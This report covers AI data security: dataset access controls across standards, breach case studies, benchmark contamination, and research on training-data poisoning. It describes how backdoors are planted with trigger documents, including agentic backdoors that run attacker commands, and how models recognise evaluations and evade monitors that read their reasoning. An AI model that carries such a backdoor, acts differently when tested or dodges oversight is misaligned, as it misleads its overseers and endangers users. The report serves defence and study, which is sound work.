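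The strongest reading also fails for a filter that refuses every message, which is useless but can't be jailbroken. Any convincing impossibility result has to deal with this trade-off between security and usefulness. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) does so for agents that run programs. It proves that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one, where danger depends on what the program does. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if its owner accepts that it will block some safe ones too.

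Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. It has the same gap, and also the difficulty that a maximum length makes the number of prompts finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones exists in principle, even though nobody could write it down.

The theorem also doesn't help with practical questions, such as how hard the next jailbreak will be to find or how often to test. It applies equally to a model that costs $58 to break and one that costs more than $14,000. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to break a model, so defenders can still make attacks harder.

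NIST's practical advice is sound even without the theorem, because the contests and expert tests support it. NIST recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to guardrails against newly found attacks, and preparation to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev's stated goal is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. Preparing for a successful attack is probably the most neglected of the three recommendations. The broadband company's login check on the lookup service does this by limiting what a successful jailbreak can reach, even a previously unseen one.

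### Models that recognise a test

All these methods rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no case in which a model wrote about intending to underperform, but in a few cases models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently.

The November 2026 system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more evidence of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi expects OpenAI's future models always to recognise tests unless the company changes course. OpenAI's results don't show how much recognising tests changed the model's behaviour. But in September, OpenAI acknowledged in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures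 does not establish reliability across settings".

A model's ability to recognise a test matters more in some tests than in others. An obvious jailbreak typed into the broadband company's chat window looks the same whether it comes from a tester or a thief, so a model that becomes cautious when it sees one will be cautious with both. Recognition is a bigger problem when the tester wants to know what an agent does unprompted, or whether it obeys an instruction buried in an email. The agent may recognise the test from a mailbox with six messages and a customer called Test User.

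Testers can make the setting more realistic, for instance by replaying real conversations with the personal details replaced. They can also report results separately for runs in which the model mentions being tested. Suppose an agent follows a planted instruction in 13 of 200 runs, or 6.5%. Its reasoning mentions a test in 80 of the 200 runs, and it follows the instruction in one of those 80. It follows the instruction in 12 of the other 120, or 10%. The 10% figure is the better guide to live use, though it may still be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

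Reading a model's reasoning will become less useful if models get better at evading this monitoring. Researchers are also trying to detect from a model's internal activity whether it recognises that it is being tested, but UK AISI found that such a detector became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. A deployer without access to the weights can't use these detectors. Its best check is to record what the agent does in live use and compare that with the test results, particularly for actions its testers expected it to refuse.

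## Controlling who can read and alter the datasets

The testers attacking the broadband company's assistant had almost no chance of guessing that the phrase "blue heron" earned a free year of service. The company had a better chance of stopping the attack earlier, when someone added 60 planted chats to the training data, but it needed rules about who could alter the dataset. It also needs rules about who can read the data, and training data and test data need different rules.

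### Why the three datasets need different rules

| Dataset | Harm from reading it | Harm from altering it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Personal records or trade secrets leak | The model learns the wrong behaviour |
| Validation data | Records leak | The team chooses a worse version |
| Test data | Records leak, and developers can tune the model to the answers | A fault disappears from the results |

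Developers compare many versions of a model on the same validation data, so the best version's score is partly due to luck. If they also use test scores to choose a version, they lose their only unbiased measure of its performance.

Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model on the same 400 cases, and every version has a true accuracy of 90%. Chance alone spreads the scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the versions made their errors independently, the best of the 20 would score about 92.8%. In practice, versions of one model tend to fail on the same cases, so the best score would overstate accuracy by less, but it would still overstate it even if nobody cheated or opened the test file.

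AI developers usually can't protect customers' records by developing with invented ones, as ordinary software teams can, because the model has to learn from real cases. OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, notes in its *General controls* guidance that AI development environments therefore typically hold sensitive data, and so need stronger protection than developers are used to.

### HITRUST's requirement in full

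HITRUST covers datasets in requirement 11.01cAISecSystem.6, which has six elements:

1. The organisation restricts all access to the data it uses to train, test and validate models, following least privilege.
2. It does the same for fine-tuning data.
3. It does the same for the original documents that a product looks up before answering (retrieval-augmented generation).
4. It does the same for embeddings of those documents, the lists of numbers that represent each passage's meaning and help the software find relevant ones.
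5. It follows its own access policy, including approvals, revocations and periodic reviews.
6. It follows its own login policy, which must call for multi-factor authentication or a similar level of protection.

The requirement applies to any assessed system, generative or not, whose model learned from data. Its fourth element is easy to overlook, but someone who copies embeddings can often recover much of the text they were made from. A company that restricts access to its documents but not to the embeddings would therefore protect little.

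HITRUST treats reading and altering alike, sets no interval for reviews, and puts training, validation and test data in a single element. A company could let the same three developers read all the data, argue that each needs the access, and probably pass, even though this would protect its customers' records but not its test results.

### What the other frameworks add

The Cloud Security Alliance gives model providers the most specific advice, spread over several controls:

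- IAM-04: different people prepare the training data and evaluate the model, and access to training data is separate from access to the trained weights.
- IAM-06: the provider keeps a matrix that links each role to the stages of development it works on.
- IAM-08: it reviews access at least once a year, and compares permissions with project dates to find any that outlived the work.
- IAM-10: access to training data has a time limit and needs the data owner's approval.
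- IAM-13: staff use multi-factor authentication to reach raw training data.
- DSP-15: the data owner authorises any copying of live data into a development environment.
- DSP-23: datasets have versions, and every modification goes through an approval process.

Much of this detail is in the guidelines rather than the controls. IAM-04 only requires organisations to separate duties, so a provider could divide them differently and still argue that it complies.

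NIST's control AC-3 requires systems to enforce whatever access the organisation has approved, and AC-6 requires least privilege. In its January 2026 outline, NIST lists AC-3 without any AI guidance so far. Under AC-6, it advises separate accounts for automated systems and applies least privilege to AI agents as well as people. It expects that the access each agent or person needs will change as a model moves from training to use. NIST also proposes including SI-12(2), which minimises personal information in testing, training and research.

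The "Data for AI systems" controls in ISO/IEC 42001 (A.7) cover how an organisation acquires and prepares data, and the data's quality and provenance, but none of them restricts access to it. According to OWASP, the standard also doesn't explain how to trace data through development, or how and when engineers use sensitive data.

An organisation with both ISO certificates has to rely on ISO/IEC 27001 for access controls. Control A.8.3 restricts access to information under the organisation's policy, A.8.31 separates development, test and live environments, and A.8.33 protects test information. These controls fit AI awkwardly. A.8.31 assumes that developers can work without live data. A.8.33 mainly covers copies of real records used to test software, and the accompanying guidance is to delete those copies straight after testing. A company that deleted its model's test data could not test the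 next version on the same cases.

ISO/IEC 27090, an AI security standard published in October 2026, may help, but it only gives guidance, so organisations can't get certified against it.

SOC 2's CC6 criteria are general too. A company must authorise users before giving them access, remove access they no longer need, and consider least privilege and separation of duties. Because the criteria cover all kinds of data, an auditor could write a favourable report without asking about training data.

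According to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary by a software architecture project, the European standard calls for protecting training data, weights and configurations against unauthorised access. It also calls for dedicated development and tuning environments, with technical controls that enforce least privilege. Non-public training data should exist only in those environments.

The NSA (2025) published guidance on AI data security with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is advisory and offers no certification, but it is the most detailed text here on proving that nobody has altered a dataset.

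| Framework | Access to training data | Keeping test data from developers |
|---|---|---|
| HITRUST | Least privilege, for every dataset by name | Not mentioned |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Time limits and owner's approval | Partly, through separate preparation and evaluation |
| NIST AC-3 and AC-6, with the 2026 outline | Least privilege, down to specific datasets | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 42001 A.7 | Not restricted | Not mentioned |
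| ISO/IEC 27001 A.8.3, A.8.31, A.8.33 | Restricted like other information | Not mentioned |
| SOC 2 CC6 | Restricted like other data | Not mentioned |
| ETSI | Least privilege in a dedicated environment | Protected from outsiders, not from developers |
| NSA | Controls that match the data's sensitivity | Requires sets that don't overlap |

All these frameworks are weakest in the right-hand column. A company that wants trustworthy test results has to write its own rule, as the X-ray company in the FDA example did when it kept its training staff from accessing its test images.

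### Permissions for people and programs

Suppose a hospital has 60,000 hip X-rays and wants to train a model that finds fractures. It can grant permissions in two main ways, both of which NIST offers as optional extensions to AC-3.

With role-based access control, the hospital attaches permissions to jobs, so everyone with the role "labeller" has the same permissions. This is easy to understand and review but becomes clumsy when the hospital runs many projects. For example, five roles in each of 12 projects make 60 roles to maintain.

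With attribute-based access control, software applies a rule to facts about the person, the data and the time of the request. The rule might let a researcher open an X-ray if both belong to the same project, the project has not ended and the patient has not withdrawn consent. One rule then serves all 12 projects. But if nobody enters a project's end date, its researchers keep their access after it ends. It is also harder to give a reviewer a list of everyone who can open a particular file. Many organisations combine the methods, using roles to set broad limits and attributes for the details.

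Programs also need permissions, which they get through service accounts. The hospital's training pipeline should have its own account that can read the approved images and save candidate weights, but cannot edit images or put a model into use. Most engineers then don't need to open the whole dataset themselves.

A service account also creates an indirect route to the data. An engineer who isn't allowed to read the X-rays but can edit the pipeline's code could add a line that copies them somewhere else. The Cloud Security Alliance addresses this in MDS-01, which has providers limit by role who can view, modify or deploy the pipeline's code. The hospital should review changes to that code as strictly as it reviews requests for the data.

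### Snapshots, manifests, encryption and logs

Permissions limit who can alter a dataset, and a signed snapshot shows whether anyone has. The NSA recommends roughly the following procedure:

1. The hospital signs a manifest with a hash for every image and label.
2. Staff never overwrite an entry. A correction goes in as a new entry, and the person who made it signs it.
3. Before each training run, the software checks the signatures. If the check fails, it stops the run, and staff audit the whole database.

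M3AAWG's *AI Model Lifecycle Security Best Common Practices* (2025), from an industry group that fights email and messaging abuse, makes hash checks mandatory but only recommends signatures. Hash checks alone are not enough if the hospital worries about insiders, who may be able to change the stored hashes along with the labels.

A manifest also catches changes that are too small for statistical checks. If an attacker relabels 60 of 48,000 training images, the share labelled as fractures moves by at most 0.125 percentage points, well within normal variation, but the hashes of all 60 entries change.

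An append-only store conflicts with a patient's request for deletion. The NSA accepts that organisations may need to remove old material, and the Cloud Security Alliance suggests cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the key to encrypted data. If the hospital encrypts each patient's images with a separate key, it can delete one patient's images by destroying their key and leave the rest of the store intact. It then has to make a new snapshot without those images, and it can no longer reproduce earlier training runs exactly.

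Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but OWASP notes that it hardly helps if every user can read the data through the database application. Protection is stronger if only the engineers who prepare the data have the keys, and data scientists work with fields that stay encrypted. This works for a patient number, which the model doesn't need, but not for an image that a researcher has to look at.

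Logs record how people use their access. The Cloud Security Alliance wants each entry to include the purpose of the access, and M3AAWG recommends recording every addition, amendment and deletion. The hospital should send the logs somewhere the data team can't edit them, and set alerts for unusual behaviour, such as a labeller opening 9,000 images in a day instead of the usual 200. OWASP also suggests decoys, such as a fake data server with "lab" in its name. Staff have no reason to open a decoy, so even one visit is worth investigating.

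### Custody of the test set

The hospital gives the test set to an evaluator who doesn't report to the development team. The evaluator's software divides the images before the developers receive any of them:

1. It computes a keyed hash of each patient's number, which nobody can reproduce without the secret key.
2. It turns the result into a digit from 0 to 9.
3. Patients with digits 0 to 7 go into the training data, those with 8 into the validation data and those with 9 into the test data.

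This produces about 48,000 training, 6,000 validation and 6,000 test images. A patient who returns next year will get the same digit, so the new X-ray will go into the same set as the old ones. Dividing by image would be a mistake, because X-rays of the same hip could end up in different sets and the model could score well by recognising a metal implant. The NSA asks for sets without overlap. A hash comparison will find identical files, but it won't match an X-ray to a cropped copy.

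The developers then hand over a model, and the evaluator returns a score for each agreed group of patients but no results for individual images. The evaluator also logs every run. There has to be a limit on runs, or the developers could submit 20 versions and pick the one that scored best by chance.

Developers will reasonably ask to see the fractures their model missed so they can fix it. The evaluator can release some of those images, but should then move every X-ray of the patients shown in them out of the test set and add new patients. The hospital needs a steady supply of new cases for this, which is difficult for rare injuries.

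### Labelling contractors

Labellers decide what the model learns to call a fracture, and many of them work for outside firms. The hospital can limit both what they see and how much any one of them can change:

- They see one assigned batch of images at a time, with names removed, in a browser tool that blocks downloads.
- Two people label each image independently, and a radiologist settles disagreements.
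- The contract names any subcontractors, and requires the firm to delete its copies and report departures within a day.

The Cloud Security Alliance also expects providers to check that labellers know the subject and are trained for the task, which protects against honest errors.

Mixing in images with known answers, as many labelling projects do, is a poor defence against sabotage. Suppose 50 images in a batch of 1,000 are hidden checks, and a labeller deliberately gets 2% of the batch wrong. The chance of failing at least one check is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An honest labeller who makes mistakes 2% of the time has the same chance, so the result doesn't show whether the errors were deliberate. Independent second labels work much better, unless both labellers work for the same firm and cooperate.

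### An access table for the hospital

| Who | Training data | Validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Reads originals, writes masked versions | Reads originals, writes masked versions | No access |
| Labeller | Reads assigned images, writes labels | Reads assigned images, writes labels | No access |
| Training pipeline | Reads approved snapshots | Reads approved snapshots | No access |
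| Evaluator | No access | No access | Reads and writes |
| Outside auditor | Reads manifests and logs, and sees sample images under supervision | Same | Same |
| Data owner (head of radiology) | Reads samples, approves new versions and access | Same | Same |

Nobody in the table can both write a dataset and approve it. The table includes the data owner because neither the engineer nor the evaluator should approve their own work. The hospital's radiologists label the test images for the evaluator, so the contractor's labellers never see them.

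Only the pipeline's account handles both the training data and the weights, so it is the most valuable one to steal. The evaluation software needs a separate account that can read the test data and candidate weights. If the two programs shared an account, a careless change to the pipeline could add test images to the training data, which would inflate the scores.

The auditor can do most of the work without seeing a patient's image, by comparing hashes to check that the snapshot is intact and reading logs to see who opened it. The auditor's account should expire when the audit ends.

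### When a labeller leaves

On 2 September, the labelling firm tells the hospital that one of its labellers will leave on Friday 11 September. HITRUST requires the hospital to follow its own policy on revoking access. The Cloud Security Alliance goes further and asks providers to remove people's access, including passwords, software keys, cloud roles and open sessions, as soon as they leave or change projects.

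- **11 September, 17:00.** The hospital's identity system disables the account, closes the labeller's open session and cancels a key that the labelling tool had stored. Disabling the password alone might have left the session running all weekend.
- **11 September, 17:20.** A script tries to open an image with the old login, fails and records the result.
- **14 September.** The data team checks the labeller's last 30 days. The log shows 4,210 images opened and 4,070 labelled. The other 140 match an unfinished batch, which the team gives to someone else.
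- **15 September.** The training pipeline refuses to start.

The pipeline has stopped because a labeller signed 4,070 labels with a key that the hospital has since revoked. M3AAWG recommends checking for revoked signatures at training time. This makes sense if someone has stolen the key, but not if its owner has only changed jobs. The hospital should add a trusted timestamp to each signature and accept signatures made before the revocation, unless it suspects that someone misused the key earlier. Without this rule, staff will be tempted to turn off the check.

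The quarterly review on 1 October finds that the revocation missed a shared account, which the firm's labellers used for urgent work. The person who left still knows the password. The hospital closes the account and gives each labeller an individual login. The Cloud Security Alliance allows shared accounts only with a checkout system, which assigns the account to one named person for a set time.

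The process also depends on the firm giving notice. If it had forgotten until 30 September, the labeller would have kept access for 19 days after leaving. If the permission had expired every 14 days unless the data owner renewed it, access would have ended within two weeks, even without notice.

### Where access controls are hard to apply

On a shared research cluster, many teams run programs on the same machines. Files often sit in common storage that everyone in a department can read, programs leave temporary copies behind, and administrators can usually open everything. The hospital can run each program under its user's own identity, encrypt temporary storage and wipe it afterwards, or reserve machines for patient data. Reserved machines are safest, but they sit unused when the project doesn't need them.

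Computational notebooks save code together with its results, so a researcher who displays ten rows of a patient table has saved ten patients' details in the file. Colleagues then copy the notebook or store it with the project's code, and the permissions on the original table don't apply to the copies. A hospital can provide a workspace that blocks downloads, and strip results from notebooks before anyone shares them. It can also add an invented patient to the dataset and search its other systems for the name. If the name turns up in a notebook, staff know where a copy went, but there may be other copies even if the search finds nothing.

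Removing names doesn't make such copies harmless. OWASP warns that other details, such as places and times, can often reveal a person's identity. It recommends deleting fields that don't improve the model's performance, which works better because data the hospital hasn't kept can't leak.

The weights are harder still to deal with, because a model can retain parts of its training data. M3AAWG recommends giving weights the same classification as the most sensitive data used to train them. The NSA says that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If the hospital applied this guidance strictly, it would have to guard the fracture model as closely as the X-rays and could hardly share it with another hospital. The guidance is a sensible starting point, but the hospital needs a way to justify exceptions.

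Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. It adds random noise during training and guarantees that including or leaving out a record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. With ε = 8, which developers sometimes accept to preserve accuracy, it is about 3,000. That guarantee is weak, although real attackers may learn much less than it allows. A hospital that relies on differential privacy to share its model should therefore report the ε it used.

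Model weights also make deletion harder. The Cloud Security Alliance asks providers to delete a person's data on request and to update or retrain the model "where feasible". Retraining the fracture model might take a few hours, so the hospital could collect requests and retrain once a month. A company that spent months training a large language model won't retrain it to meet one person's request.

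Finally, access controls slow researchers down. Suppose eight researchers each make three data requests a month and each approval takes two working days. If they could do no other work while waiting, they would lose 48 of their roughly 170 combined working days each month. Most would find other work, so the real loss is smaller. Slow approvals also weaken security, because researchers who expect a wait ask for more access than they need, keep it after a project ends and save private copies in case they need the data again.

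The hospital could automatically approve requests for masked training images from researchers on the project, and keep manual approval for original images and the test set. If automatic approval covered 90% of requests, the average wait would fall from 48 days to about five. Only the few people with a reason to see an original image or a test case would still face delays.

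## What has gone wrong with poisoned, leaked and contaminated data

Access rules slow researchers down, so a company needs to know how much harm they prevent. The evidence on poisoning comes mostly from researchers who poisoned their own models, while the evidence on leaks and contaminated tests comes from real companies and a benchmark that much of the industry relied on.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

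Researchers used to assume that, to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. This would make larger models harder to poison, because 0.1% of a larger corpus is more text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and further copies of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models learned from 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

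Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training data.

The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 had no such effect. In the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

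Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers, some of them poisoned to make the model answer in German when it saw a trigger. At all three sizes, the attack worked more than 80% of the time once the set contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The team also trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the amount of clean data made little difference. By this measure, the 60 "blue heron" chats planted in the broadband company's training data would have been about enough for the attack to work.

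The experiments have limits. Gibberish and German are simple behaviours, and further training can weaken a backdoor. After about 100 extra examples of German questions with English answers, the trigger worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo less than 30% of the time, and similar training almost removed the backdoor from a smaller open model. But those examples corrected the behaviour that the researchers had planted, and a company that doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write such examples.

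### Follow-up work in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent run an attacker's command. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

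Each agent had 32 attempts at every prompt, and the prompt counted as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked. When the trigger was ordinary text that could turn up naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the largest model and 13.1% with the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to plant, those rates fell to 10.5% and 2.1%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks, so a release gate that measured only ordinary performance would have passed them.

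These results limit what the 250-document finding can show. Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus took about 500,000 documents. When the team cut the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run of the largest model. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend a lot on the behaviour and on how much training follows. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters more for this kind of attack.

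It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Larger models lost more of the poison here but kept more of it in the agent experiment. This may be because the first attack shifted a general preference, while the agent attack linked a trigger to a fixed command. Neither team trained a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

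An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything probably does need to poison a share of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying fractions of the pre-training text and found that the damage to the models' predictions of clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction. Adding clean data should therefore dilute this kind of harm, but a developer can't count on it to dilute a backdoor.

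### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, a start-up, hires experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It confirmed a breach in early April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Fortune).

The attack began in LiteLLM, a third-party open-source tool that connects programs to AI services. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, an attacker may have taken over a maintainer's publishing account, possibly with credentials stolen in an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner. The attacker then published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from any system that installed them, including Mercor's. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. Mercor sent the notice to affected experts on 25 June, almost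 three months later.

Accounts of what the intruder took differ:

- Mercor (2026) says that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. It says the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers work on their own platforms.
- The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes, and posted samples that it said included Slack messages, ticketing data and videos of contractors. Mercor had not confirmed this, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*.
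- The Next Web (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed how several AI companies select and label data and plan their training.

The last possibility worried the AI companies most, because a contractor that serves several competitors may hold all their methods. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. Meta paused its work with Mercor and later ended it, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", which is hard to reconcile with Meta's decision unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

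Multi-factor authentication, which HITRUST requires for access to training data, would probably not have stopped this attack. Programs usually log in with stored keys and no second factor, so a thief with the key gets the same access as the program. Least privilege would have helped more, because a stolen key would have been much less useful if it opened only one project's data and worked only from Mercor's own network. Keeping data on the customer's platform also helps, and Mercor says this protected many of its customers.

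Mercor says it now audits the outside software it uses, changes its credentials regularly and has tightened its cloud policies. Changing credentials does little against a six-day intrusion unless it happens almost daily. Controlling software updates might do more. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's release process was compromised again on 21 October 2026, when an attacker published version 1.107.0 with credential-stealing malware. LiteLLM withdrew the release the same day. Customers that installed new versions automatically could have lost their keys. Waiting a week and checking each file against an approved hash would have protected them.

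### Storage links that opened too much

In July 2020, Microsoft researchers published a link on GitHub so that others could download their image-recognition models. According to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, the link gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. These files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft disabled the link in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

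The link also let anyone who found it overwrite and delete files, so the mistake put the files' integrity at risk as well as their confidentiality. An attacker could have replaced the published models with versions containing malicious code, which other researchers would then have downloaded and run.

An ordinary access review would probably have missed the problem, because Microsoft's Azure cloud service keeps no record when this type of link is created and the storage account still looked private to its administrators. The best opportunity to catch it came in October 2021, when the link was due to expire and someone extended it to 2051. If a second person had been asked to approve the extension, they might have noticed that the link covered the entire account. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything shared publicly, which would have limited the exposure even if nobody had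 noticed the mistake.

Companies still make similar errors. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that in August 2026 researchers found 17.6 million files in an Azure storage area that anyone could open. The files belonged to 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. They included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and some from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that the company closed the storage about a month later, and that nobody outside knows how long it had been open. The files were customer records of the kind that the broadband company uses for fine-tuning, though they were not a training set.

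### Benchmarks that models have already seen

Contamination happens when test material gets into the training data. A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies used to compare models. Each task describes a fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects and supplies the code as it was before the fix. The model proposes a change and passes if the change satisfies tests the model can't see. The projects are public, so the original fixes are too, and many AI companies train on those projects.

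OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5 question three models (a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much each one revealed that GPT-5 hadn't already told it. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

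Benchmark tasks that leak into training data can change how models rank. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's tasks were in model A's training data. Model A solves 95% of those tasks and 60% of the rest, so it scores 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. Model B was trained on none of the tasks and solves 64%. A buyer who compared the scores would choose model A, although model B is better at new tasks.

The effect on SWE-bench Verified was larger because many of its tests were faulty. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass such a test when a better programmer would fail. In one case, GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning a parameter that the task didn't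 mention and the software version that introduced it.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The model may not have solved all 31 from memory, but exposure to the tasks in training could account for a gain as large as that half-year of apparent progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

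Access control couldn't have prevented this, because the material was public before anyone made a benchmark from it. Test makers have responded in several ways:

- Newly written tasks: experts write problems privately instead of taking them from public material, so models are less likely to have seen them. OpenAI did this for GDPval, its test of professional work, but it is expensive.
- Held-back sections: SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from public, held-out and commercial code, according to the software company Tessl.
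- Password protection: this stops crawlers from collecting a published test, as long as nobody reposts it.
- Canary strings: the makers put a unique string in every test file, and developers remove any document that contains it from their training data. This depends on the developers actually doing so, and on copies keeping the string.

When OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, which is a separate problem from contamination. Unpublished tests are harder for outsiders to check, and each use sends the questions to the company whose model is being tested. A deployer is better off with test cases drawn from its own work and kept by someone outside the development team, and with a contract that bars the supplier from training on them.

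### Poison that arrives from the public web

Access control can't prevent all poisoning, because much of the data comes from sources the developer doesn't control, such as comments that strangers post under news articles.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would reach a training set. They simulated the attack on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without posting anything. About 3.4% of the pages had a detectable comment section. Planted comments survived text extraction on 71.9% of those pages, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the language and quality filters. Together, these rates mean that a planted comment would reach the training set from about 0.13% of pages. To insert 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software could do.

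Developers have several partial defences. They can use only trusted sources, but Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the large open corpus that the researchers used for comparison, so a short list of approved sites would leave very little text. A less drastic option is to strip out comment sections before training, which would close this route but would not stop attackers from planting text on pages they own.

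Filters have to be nearly perfect, because if an attacker gets 2,500 documents into the collected data, a filter that removes 90% of them still leaves 250. Existing filters screen for poor writing rather than poison, and pages with planted comments passed them almost as often as pages with ordinary ones. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. The poison in the agent experiment was harder to spot than gibberish, because the most effective version was ordinary-looking technical prose.

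Provenance records help a developer respond to poisoning, though they don't prevent it. With a dated, hashed snapshot, the developer can tell whether someone has replaced a page since it was collected. If a source turns out to be poisoned, the records show which models were trained on it. Retraining a large model is still very expensive, so the developer may have to rely on fine-tuning and on limits in the product instead.

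Access control is much more effective for fine-tuning data than for web data. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents in a company's set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples and another 250 in a web corpus of 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each.

| | Fine-tuning set | Web corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share | 1 in 40 | About 1 in a million |
| Chance that 200 random documents include a poisoned one | 99% | 0.02% |
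| Time to read everything, at a minute each | About 170 hours | Over 2,000 working years |
| Who can add a document | A few people with permission | Anyone with a website or a comment box |

A company can realistically read all its fine-tuning data and decide who adds to it. It also has more reason to be careful with this data, because an insider needs to write only a few dozen poisoned examples. In the hospital's labelling project, 60 would be less than a day's work for one person. If 60 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, a random sample of 200 would include at least one about 70% of the time, and a sample of 500 about 95% of the time. The reviewer would still have to recognise the poison. Most people would question a chat that gives a customer a free year, but they could easily miss a slightly wrong dosage or an insecure line of code.

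Random sampling is therefore a minimum. The company can also require a second person to approve every batch, record who contributed each example, and search for phrases that are common in one contributor's work and rare in everyone else's. The last check could have caught "blue heron", as long as the insider had not spread the 60 chats across several accounts. Shared logins, like the one the labelling firm used for urgent work, would make that check useless.

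Most companies that fine-tune a model start from one that someone else pre-trained on web data, so they can inherit a backdoor however well they guard their own files. Hu and colleagues consider monitoring what an agent does more practical than guaranteeing clean data. Their backdoor, whatever its trigger, could do harm only when the agent ran the attacker's command. A deployer can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only the commands its task needs, and require a person to approve anything risky.

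## How an assessor checks the controls

A buyer usually can't see whether a supplier has a second person approve each batch of training data or runs its agents in isolation, so the buyer relies on an assessor. The assessor examines evidence of these controls and reports whether the supplier meets each requirement fully, partly or not at all.

### From requirement to finding

Assessors have four main methods. Suppose a company's policy is that nobody may release a new system prompt without approval:

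- Interview: the assessor asks engineers how they release a prompt and who approves it.
- Inspection: the assessor reads the policy and the records of past releases.
- Sampling: the assessor picks some releases from the full list and looks for the approval of each.
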